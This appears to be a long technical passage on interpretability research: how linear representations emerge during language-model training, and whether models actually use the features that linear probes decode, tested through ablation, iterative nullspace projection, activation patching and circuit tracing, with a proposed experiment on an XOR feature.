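| 0 | 0% | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.802 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.831 |

The two phases overlap here because the model sees new facts throughout training, so it is still memorising some when it can already judge the truth of others. The AUROC at step 0 is 0.383 but should be near 0.5, so these estimates have errors of about 0.1 and are too imprecise to show exactly when the onset occurs. Normalisation also didn't seem to be responsible for the truth signal in Pythia-6.9B, where the signal built up gradually over many layers.

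### Counting exposures instead of steps

If a model has to memorise facts before it can compute features from them, how often it has seen those facts may matter more than the number of training steps. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this for 25 factual relations, such as a country's capital, in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They counted how often the two terms of each fact occurred together in the training data. For the OLMo models, they counted these co-occurrences up to each of eight checkpoints.

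They did not use probes. For each relation, they took the activation s of the subject at a middle layer and the activation o from which the model predicts the answer, and approximated the computation between them as

o ≈ Ws + b

They estimated the matrix W and the vector b from the model's derivatives on eight examples. To test these estimates, they used them to edit the activation for one subject and checked whether the model then gave another subject's answer. The success rate of these edits had a correlation of 0.82 with the number of co-occurrences.

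Above a certain average number of co-occurrences, the mean success rate was over 90%:

| Model | Co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 1,097 |
| OLMo-7B | 1,998 |
| OLMo-1B | 4,447 |

The paper's abstract assigns the first two figures to the wrong models. The thresholds held at every checkpoint, so a common relation could become linear very early in training. At OLMo-7B's threshold, a relation whose facts each appear about 49 times per billion tokens would become linear by the first checkpoint, at 41 billion tokens. A relation whose facts each appear once per billion tokens would need two trillion tokens.

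Frequency is not the only condition. OLMo-7B gave the correct constellation for a star 84% of the time when the prompt included examples, although stars and their constellations had co-occurred only about 21 times on average. The edits for this relation succeeded 44% of the time, so the model could produce many of the facts without representing the relation linearly. It's hard to say from three models how the threshold depends on model size.

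### Gradients before decodability

A probe's learning curve doesn't show whether training is acting on the feature at a given moment. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, propose a measure called Concept Energy for this. They calculated it at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B for 12 properties, including parts of speech, named entities and word frequencies. For each layer and checkpoint, it takes five steps:

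1. Train a linear probe for the concept and take the k directions that its weights span. The probe for parts of speech had 15.
2. Compute the gradient g of the model's next-token loss with respect to the activation at several thousand positions in ordinary text. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activation would raise the loss fastest.
3. Let g_U be the part of g that lies along the concept's k directions, and calculate the concept's share of the squared gradient length: π = Σ‖g_U‖² / Σ‖g‖².
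4. Divide π by k/d, where d is the length of the activation. This is the share that k random directions would capture on average. Take the base-2 logarithm of the result.
5. Do the same for a probe trained on random labels for words, and subtract its value.

In Pythia-410M, d is 1,024, so 15 random directions would capture about 1.5% of the squared gradient length. If the directions for parts of speech capture 6% and the control probe's capture 3%, the logarithms are about 2 and 1, and the Concept Energy is their difference, 1. When both probes have the same number of directions, the formula simplifies to log₂(π for the concept / π for the control).

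Wang and colleagues compared the first clear peak in Concept Energy with the moment when the probe's selectivity rose fastest. The peak came first for 11 of the 12 properties in Pythia-410M and for 9 in Pythia-1B. So loss gradients tended to concentrate on a concept's directions before the concept became much easier to decode.

This order depends partly on the choice of peak. Almost half the curves had more than one peak, and taking the first favours an early date. With the highest peak instead, the energy came first for 8 properties in the smaller model and 7 in the larger. With the step at which half the total energy had accumulated, it came first for only 4 in each. It is also hard to tell which came first when successive checkpoints are a factor of two apart.

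The moment of fastest improvement also differs from the moment when a probe passes its baseline. Wang and colleagues also probed Pythia-410M for whether the next verb should be singular or plural. Selectivity rose fastest at around step 300, and Concept Energy peaked at about the same time. By about step 1,000, the probe had reached 93%, passing the 85% baseline set by a classifier that saw only the last word before the verb. The model's own choices between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences improved fastest at around step 1,400.

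### When the outputs catch up

The delay between the probe's success and the model's own correct choices may come from the readout, the last matrix in the network, which turns the final activation into a score for each possible next token. The model has to learn this matrix too. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, give the example of "The keys to the cabinet" in Pythia-1B at step 1,000. The model scores "is" above "are" with the readout from that checkpoint, but the same activation gives "are" with the readout from the end of training.

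Researchers found that Pythia's readout reorganises early, between about 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. By then, linear probes could already decode information that the model's outputs didn't yet show. A probe compared only with chance can date a feature too early, and their controls included probes on the untrained model (step 0), on the prompt's tokens and on random numbers. In small models they trained, raising the learning rate for the readout alone made the information appear in the outputs sooner, so testing a model's answers can date a feature too late.

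*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) used crosscoders to study what changes during this period. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once, which lets researchers follow each latent from one checkpoint to the next. In Pythia-1B, accuracy on choosing the right verb form rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens (roughly steps 60 to 2,000).

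For each latent, they estimated its effect on this choice at different checkpoints and divided by the total across checkpoints, which shows when it mattered most. One latent that responded to the word piece "ans", as in "vans", had 53% of its effect at 1 billion training tokens and 15% at 286 billion. Another, for plural nouns that refer to people, had 2% at 1 billion and 68% at 4 billion. This is consistent with the model recognising word pieces first and grammatical categories later. Latents that respond to a single token also occur in random networks, so the early ones may not reflect much learning.

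### Parity and XOR in small networks

Nobody knows exactly which features training should produce in a language model. Small networks allow a cleaner test because the researcher chooses the target. In one well-known task, sparse parity, the network receives n random bits and must output the parity of k of them without being told which. Without all k bits, the network can't predict the parity better than chance. With three relevant bits out of 50, there are 19,600 possible triples, and no pair of bits helps identify the right one.

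A network can therefore stay at 50% accuracy for a long time and then improve suddenly. In 2022, Boaz Barak and others showed that such networks make gradual internal progress before their accuracy improves, so a sudden jump in a learning curve doesn't mean the network itself changed suddenly.

A simpler feature can also interfere with learning XOR. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed two-layer networks trained to compute the XOR of two inputs while a third input, the shortcut, usually matches the answer. They proved that ordinary gradient descent learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast.

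The correlations at the start of training show why. If every value is coded as +1 or −1 and the shortcut agrees with the XOR in 90% of examples, the average product of the shortcut and the XOR is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The average product of either input and the XOR is zero, so neither input is useful until the network combines the two.

The shortcut then slows the learning of XOR. Under the logistic loss, an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m measures how confidently the network gives the right answer. This factor is 0.5 at m = 0 and about 0.05 at m = 3. Once the shortcut produces confident correct answers for most examples, those examples contribute little to the gradient, so training pushes the network less strongly toward learning XOR.

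At the strongest correlation LaBonte and Muthukumar consider, the shortcut still dominates after the network has seen as much data as it would need to learn the XOR alone. With a constant, weaker correlation, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the XOR but also keeps the shortcut. In the example with 90% agreement, before the network had learned any XOR, overall accuracy would reach 90% while accuracy on the remaining 10% of examples would be close to zero. A later rise in accuracy on those examples would show when the XOR appeared.

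## Does the model use a feature that a probe can decode?

The small networks trained on XOR had to output it, so any network that learned XOR also used it. But a language model can compute a feature that none of its later layers use, and a probe for that feature may still beat every baseline.

### Features that a task did not need

In an early demonstration, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) trained networks to decide whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Some networks were trained on versions of the data in which one grammatical property never varied. In one version, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. For comparison, other networks were trained on the same number of pairs from the full data.

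The probes scored almost the same on both. These are the results for a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence:

| Property | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. The words that carried the property in the test sentences didn't appear in the probe's training sentences, so the probe can't have memorised them.

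Much of the accuracy came from the word vectors, which an earlier model had learned from other text. With random starting vectors, tense accuracy for networks trained on the full data fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, accuracy was almost the same whether or not tense had varied in training. However, the automatic tense labels matched the reference labels only 89% of the time, so the "constant" data probably still contained some variation in tense.

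Ravichander and colleagues also trained networks to report whether two strings began with the same letter, "a" or "b" (the negation of XOR). They inserted a "c" later in a random half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. Probes still detected the "c" well above chance. The "c" was harder to decode from smaller networks that did the task equally well, so a network with spare capacity may keep more information about its input.

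These experiments show that networks retain information they don't need. They are weaker evidence that networks *compute* features they don't need, because tense and "c" can be read from single words or letters. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tested a feature that takes more computation. Networks read sequences containing two types of bracket. Some learned to predict the type of the innermost open bracket, and others learned to predict the number of open brackets. Jiang then probed both groups for the type, using examples matched so that bracket counts and the last four symbols predicted it with exactly 50% accuracy. In the third layer of a four-layer transformer, the probe was 96% accurate if the network had learned to predict the type and 54% accurate if it had learned to predict the number.

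So the type was decodable from these small networks only when the task required it. But that difference disappeared in a follow-up with larger pretrained models, when Jiang compared them at equal task accuracy. We therefore can't safely assume that language models compute only what the task requires.

### Deleting one direction

The simplest way to intervene on a feature is ablation, which deletes the direction that a probe reads:

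1. Train a probe and scale its weights to length 1. Call the result ŵ.
2. Run the model and replace each activation h at the chosen layer with h′ = h − (ŵ · h)ŵ.
3. Run the remaining layers on h′ and compare the output with the original.

After step 2, the old probe gives every input the same answer. Researchers often take a large change in the output as evidence that the model needs the feature, and no change as evidence that it doesn't. Jiang argues that neither conclusion follows, because the feature may still be in the activation.

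Suppose a model stores a yes/no feature y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first number. Deleting that number leaves (0, y). If the later layers read the first number, the output changes even though the feature is still available. If they read the second, the output stays the same even though it depends entirely on the feature. A new probe trained on the altered activations will score 100%, which shows that the deletion did not remove the feature.

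A change in the output therefore shows that the later layers depend on this direction, and an unchanged output shows that they can do without it, but we can't tell from either result whether they need the feature.

Jiang ran this check on four-layer networks with 128 numbers per activation. They included transformers, two versions of Mamba (an architecture that updates a running state instead of using attention) and two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU. The networks learned three tasks on sequences of 40 symbols:

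- **Parity:** report after each bit the XOR of all the bits so far.
- **Bracket depth:** report how many brackets are open, up to ten.
- **Permutations:** each symbol either swaps two of three objects or rotates all three, and the network reports which of the six possible orders results.

In 58 of the 60 cases (five architectures, three tasks and four training runs each), the new probe scored within 0.02 of the original after one deletion. The effect on task accuracy varied much more. The transformer lost about a third of its accuracy on bracket depth, but no network lost more than 4.9% on parity or permutations.

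An appendix to the paper gives average drops of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer on parity, which don't match that last figure. The argument about new probes holds whichever numbers are right, but it is less certain that a single deletion is harmless while a larger one does damage.

Deleting random directions with about as much activation variance as ŵ caused drops of at most 0.4%, so the larger drops were specific to the probe's direction. Jiang also found that deleting the parity probe's direction in a pretrained Mamba model barely changed the activations, because they varied no more along that direction than along a random one. The null result in that case therefore didn't show whether the model used parity.

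### Deleting every direction a probe can find

If a new probe can recover the feature, the researcher can delete that probe's direction too, and continue until no probe works. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used this method, called iterative nullspace projection, to test which properties BERT uses to predict words:

1. Train a linear probe for the property on BERT's last layer.
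2. Delete all the directions that its weights span.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until the newest probe is within one point of always guessing the most common label.
4. Let BERT predict words from the remaining activation.

Deleting many directions can do damage whatever they contain, so they also deleted equally many random directions. BERT predicted 94% of words correctly before any deletion, because in this experiment it could see the word it had to predict:

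| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Words correct after deletion | Words correct after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
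| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probe accuracy poorly predicted how much the model used a property. The probe for the start of a phrase beat the most common label by 26 points, but deleting that property slightly improved word prediction. The named-entity probe beat its baseline by only seven points, but deleting that property made word prediction 11 points worse. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was 0.085, although six properties are too few to rule out a real relationship.

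A property can also correlate with others, so deleting it may remove more than the researcher intended. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels as extra input and retrained the word-prediction step. With the 12 part-of-speech tags, accuracy recovered fully, to 97.3%, so losing the tags is enough to explain the damage. (This exceeds 94% because correct tags also help an intact BERT.) With dependency labels, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%. BERT's activations have 768 numbers, so deleting 738 directions had destroyed almost everything, and the result is weak evidence about whether BERT uses grammar.

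The null result for phrases applies only to the processing after the last layer, so BERT may have used phrase boundaries earlier. The result also depends on the input. When BERT had to predict masked words, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4.

Jiang repeated the procedure on the small networks, deleting up to 100 of their 128 directions. The table gives the loss as a share of the accuracy above chance, so a fall from 100% to 75% on parity would be a loss of 50%:

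| Task and network | New probe after deletion | Chance | Loss | Loss after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 52% | 50% | 97% | 0% |
| Permutations, Mamba-2 | 18% | 17% | 98% | 2% |
| Parity, transformer | 66% | 50% | 95% | 0% |
| Parity, LSTM | 86% | 50% | 97% | 0% |
| Bracket depth, transformer | 31% | 9% | 93% | 59% |

In nine of the ten network-task combinations for parity and permutations, the loss was between 78% and 98%. Jiang concludes that the networks depend on representations that had looked unimportant after a single deletion. The two Mamba-2 results support this best, because the new probes were close to chance. In the LSTM, a new probe still scored 86%, so by the paper's standard the deletion didn't test whether the network needs parity. For bracket depth, the deletion has to be smaller to be informative. The transformer lost 83% after 32 directions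 were deleted, compared with 4% for random directions.

For parity and permutations, however, nearly all these tests were on the last layer, where only normalisation and a linear readout remain. If no linear probe can decode the answer there, the readout can't either, so deleting the feature completely will almost certainly ruin the output. The test would be more informative in an earlier layer, or for a feature that isn't itself the network's output.

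In one run on a Mamba network, a new parity probe scored 51% after 23 deletions, but the network still solved the task. Normalisation may explain this, since it is nonlinear and made truth decodable in Ravfogel and colleagues' small network. Repeated deletion removes only what linear probes can find, so the model may still use the feature in a nonlinear form even if deletion doesn't affect its performance.

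The method worked less well on language models. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M on parity and deleted up to 256 of 768 directions. The losses were 71% and 89% respectively, compared with about 2% and 1% for random directions, but they varied widely between runs. Across both models on parity and bracket depth, probe accuracy fell to chance in only four of 16 cases.

The layer where a probe is most accurate may not be the layer where deleting the probe's direction does the most harm. For bracket depth in Mamba-130M, the probe reached its highest accuracy, 99.0%, in the last of the 24 layers, where deleting its direction reduced the model's performance by 0.7%. A single deletion four layers earlier reduced it by 46%.

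### Copying an activation from another input

Activation patching replaces part of one run with part of another instead of deleting anything:

1. Choose two inputs with different correct answers, a source and a target.
2. Run the source and save its activation at one layer and token.
3. Run the target, but put the saved activation in the same place.
4. Measure how far the output moves towards the source's answer.

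If s is the score that the model gives to the source's answer, the recovery is

(s in the patched run − s in the target run) / (s in the source run − s in the target run)

A recovery of 100% means that patching this one activation was enough to switch the answer completely. In Mamba-130M, patching the second-to-last layer recovered 97.5% on parity and 98.4% on bracket depth. Patching the last layer necessarily recovered 100%, because the model computes its answer from that layer's patched activation alone.

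High recovery shows that the activation contains enough information to determine the answer. It doesn't show which feature is responsible, because the patch copies everything in the activation. Low recovery may mean that the model reads the feature from another token or has already copied it elsewhere.

To isolate the feature, a researcher can copy only the component along its direction:

h′ = h(target) + [ŵ · (h(source) − h(target))]ŵ

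This kind of patch has a different weakness. Jiang cites 2024 work by Makelov and others, which found that it can change the output through a normally dormant pathway. The model then appears to use the feature, although it ordinarily produces its answer in another way.

### Tracing a probe's score back through the model

Researchers can also compare the parts of a model that produce a probe's score with the parts that produce its output. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, did this for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. Their method traces the score on one prompt:

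1. Replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates their outputs using a small number of active latents. A latent in one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones.
2. Run the prompt and freeze the attention patterns, normalisation and other nonlinear steps at their current values. The remaining effects are linear, so they can be added up.
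3. Take the probe's score, θ · h, as the target. The vector θ is the average activation of positive examples minus that of negative ones.
4. Calculate how much each latent contributes to the target, directly or through other latents, and keep those that together account for 80% of the effect.

They then repeated the tracing with the score of the model's next token as the target. Some latents appeared in both the probe's circuit and the output's, and others in only one. For toxicity in Gemma, about 190 latents were only in the probe's circuit, 347 only in the output's and 166 in both.

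The next table shows what happened in Gemma when they switched off each group. Each cell gives the change in the probe's score, followed by the share of prompts for which the most likely next token changed:

| Concept | Original score | Probe-only latents off | Output-only latents off | Shared latents off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | −61.2, 0% | −0.7, 100% | −66.0, 38% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −40.4, 0% | +0.4, 100% | −27.7, 30% |
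| Reasoning | −21.4 | +5.1, 0% | +0.5, 92% | +10.2, 17% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | −12.0, 25% | 0.0, 100% | −38.9, 67% |

The reasoning probe gave negative scores to all the test prompts, so its increases mean that the signal became weaker.

Palit and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms represent a concept and produce the output. Toxicity is a good example of a feature that a probe can decode but the model doesn't need for the next token, since the probe's score fell by more than half and no token changed. But for three of the four concepts, the shared latents affected the probe's score more than the probe-only ones did. For truthfulness, the shared latents accounted for most of the score, and removing them changed two thirds of the next tokens.

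The method also partly produces this separation. A latent counts as probe-only if tracing found that it contributed little to the next token, so switching it off should rarely change that token. The experiment did not switch off an equal number of random latents for comparison. It also measured the effect on only one token, and a model that has detected a toxic quotation might use that information several words later.

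Llama's results were similar for the next token but weaker for the concepts. Its truthfulness probe was only 55% accurate at the layer tested, and switching off the 11 or so probe-only latents did not change the score.

Tracing can also show that a probe detects something simpler than its label suggests. Two latents from Gemma's first layer largely predicted the toxicity score. One responded to insults about people's intelligence, the other to expletives and slurs. The reasoning probe had to distinguish reasoning prompts from factual-recall prompts. A latent in its circuit responded to choices such as "formal or casual" and appeared for 71 reasoning prompts but no factual-recall prompts, so the probe may have been detecting the format of the questions. A bag-of-words baseline would have been a useful check on both probes.

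### An experiment on "Alice XOR not"

To test whether LLaMA-2-13B uses "Alice XOR not", a researcher needs to remove the XOR but keep "Alice" and "not". Deleting the XOR probe's direction could damage all three, because the probe may combine the directions for the two words with their interaction.

A shift based on group averages avoids this. Write every city sentence in all four versions, and let m₀₀, m₁₀, m₀₁ and m₁₁ be the average activations at the full stop, where the first digit stands for "Alice" and the second for "not". The interaction is

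r = m₁₁ − m₁₀ − m₀₁ + m₀₀

We can subtract r/4 from the activations of sentences with neither feature or both, and add r/4 to those with exactly one. Each of the four terms then reduces the interaction by r/4, so it becomes zero. The average effects of "Alice" and "not" stay the same, because the additions and subtractions cancel out both among the sentences with each feature and among those without it.

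The experiment would then have four steps:

1. Train new probes on the shifted activations. Probes for "Alice" and "not" should still work, and the XOR probe should fall to the OR baseline of 75%. If it stays higher, the interaction also exists in a form that the averages don't capture, perhaps because it differs between cities.
2. Run the remaining layers and measure how much the predictions change, both at the full stop and in the text that follows. Elazar and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence for this, Σ p log(p/p′), where p and p′ are each token's probabilities before and after the intervention.
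3. Repeat with random vectors in place of r. They should have the same length, and the activations should vary about as much along them.
4. Probe the later layers for the XOR. They can rebuild it from "Alice" and "not", so a null result means little unless the researcher removes it there too.

Applying the same procedure to the XOR of "is true" and "contains not" would serve as a positive control, because processing negated statements requires that XOR. If removing it didn't change the model's answers about such statements, the intervention would be too weak to support a null result for "Alice XOR not".

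The explanations for XORs with no apparent use make different predictions:

| Explanation | Expected effect of removing the interaction |
|---|---|
| Interference between features | No more than after a random shift |
| Many weak traces | Worse predictions wherever the features that carry the traces matter |
| Redundant copies combined by chance | No more than after a random shift |
| A stock of functions for later layers | Little change on most text, but worse learning of new tasks from examples in the prompt |
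| ANDs computed by shared neurons | Worse predictions only where the model uses some joint function of the two features |

A harmful effect therefore wouldn't prove that the model uses the XOR, because the weak traces could belong to other useful features, and the vector r carries every joint function of "Alice" and "not", including their AND. A null result across many kinds of text, with a successful positive control, would be easier to interpret as evidence that the XOR is a by-product.

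Marks's XOR experiments tested what probes could decode, but did not test how removing the interaction would affect the model's output. The commenters' tests on Amazon reviews and Pythia-70m had the same limitation. Jiang's deletion of parity comes closest to testing this, but those networks had learned to output the XOR, so they clearly needed it.
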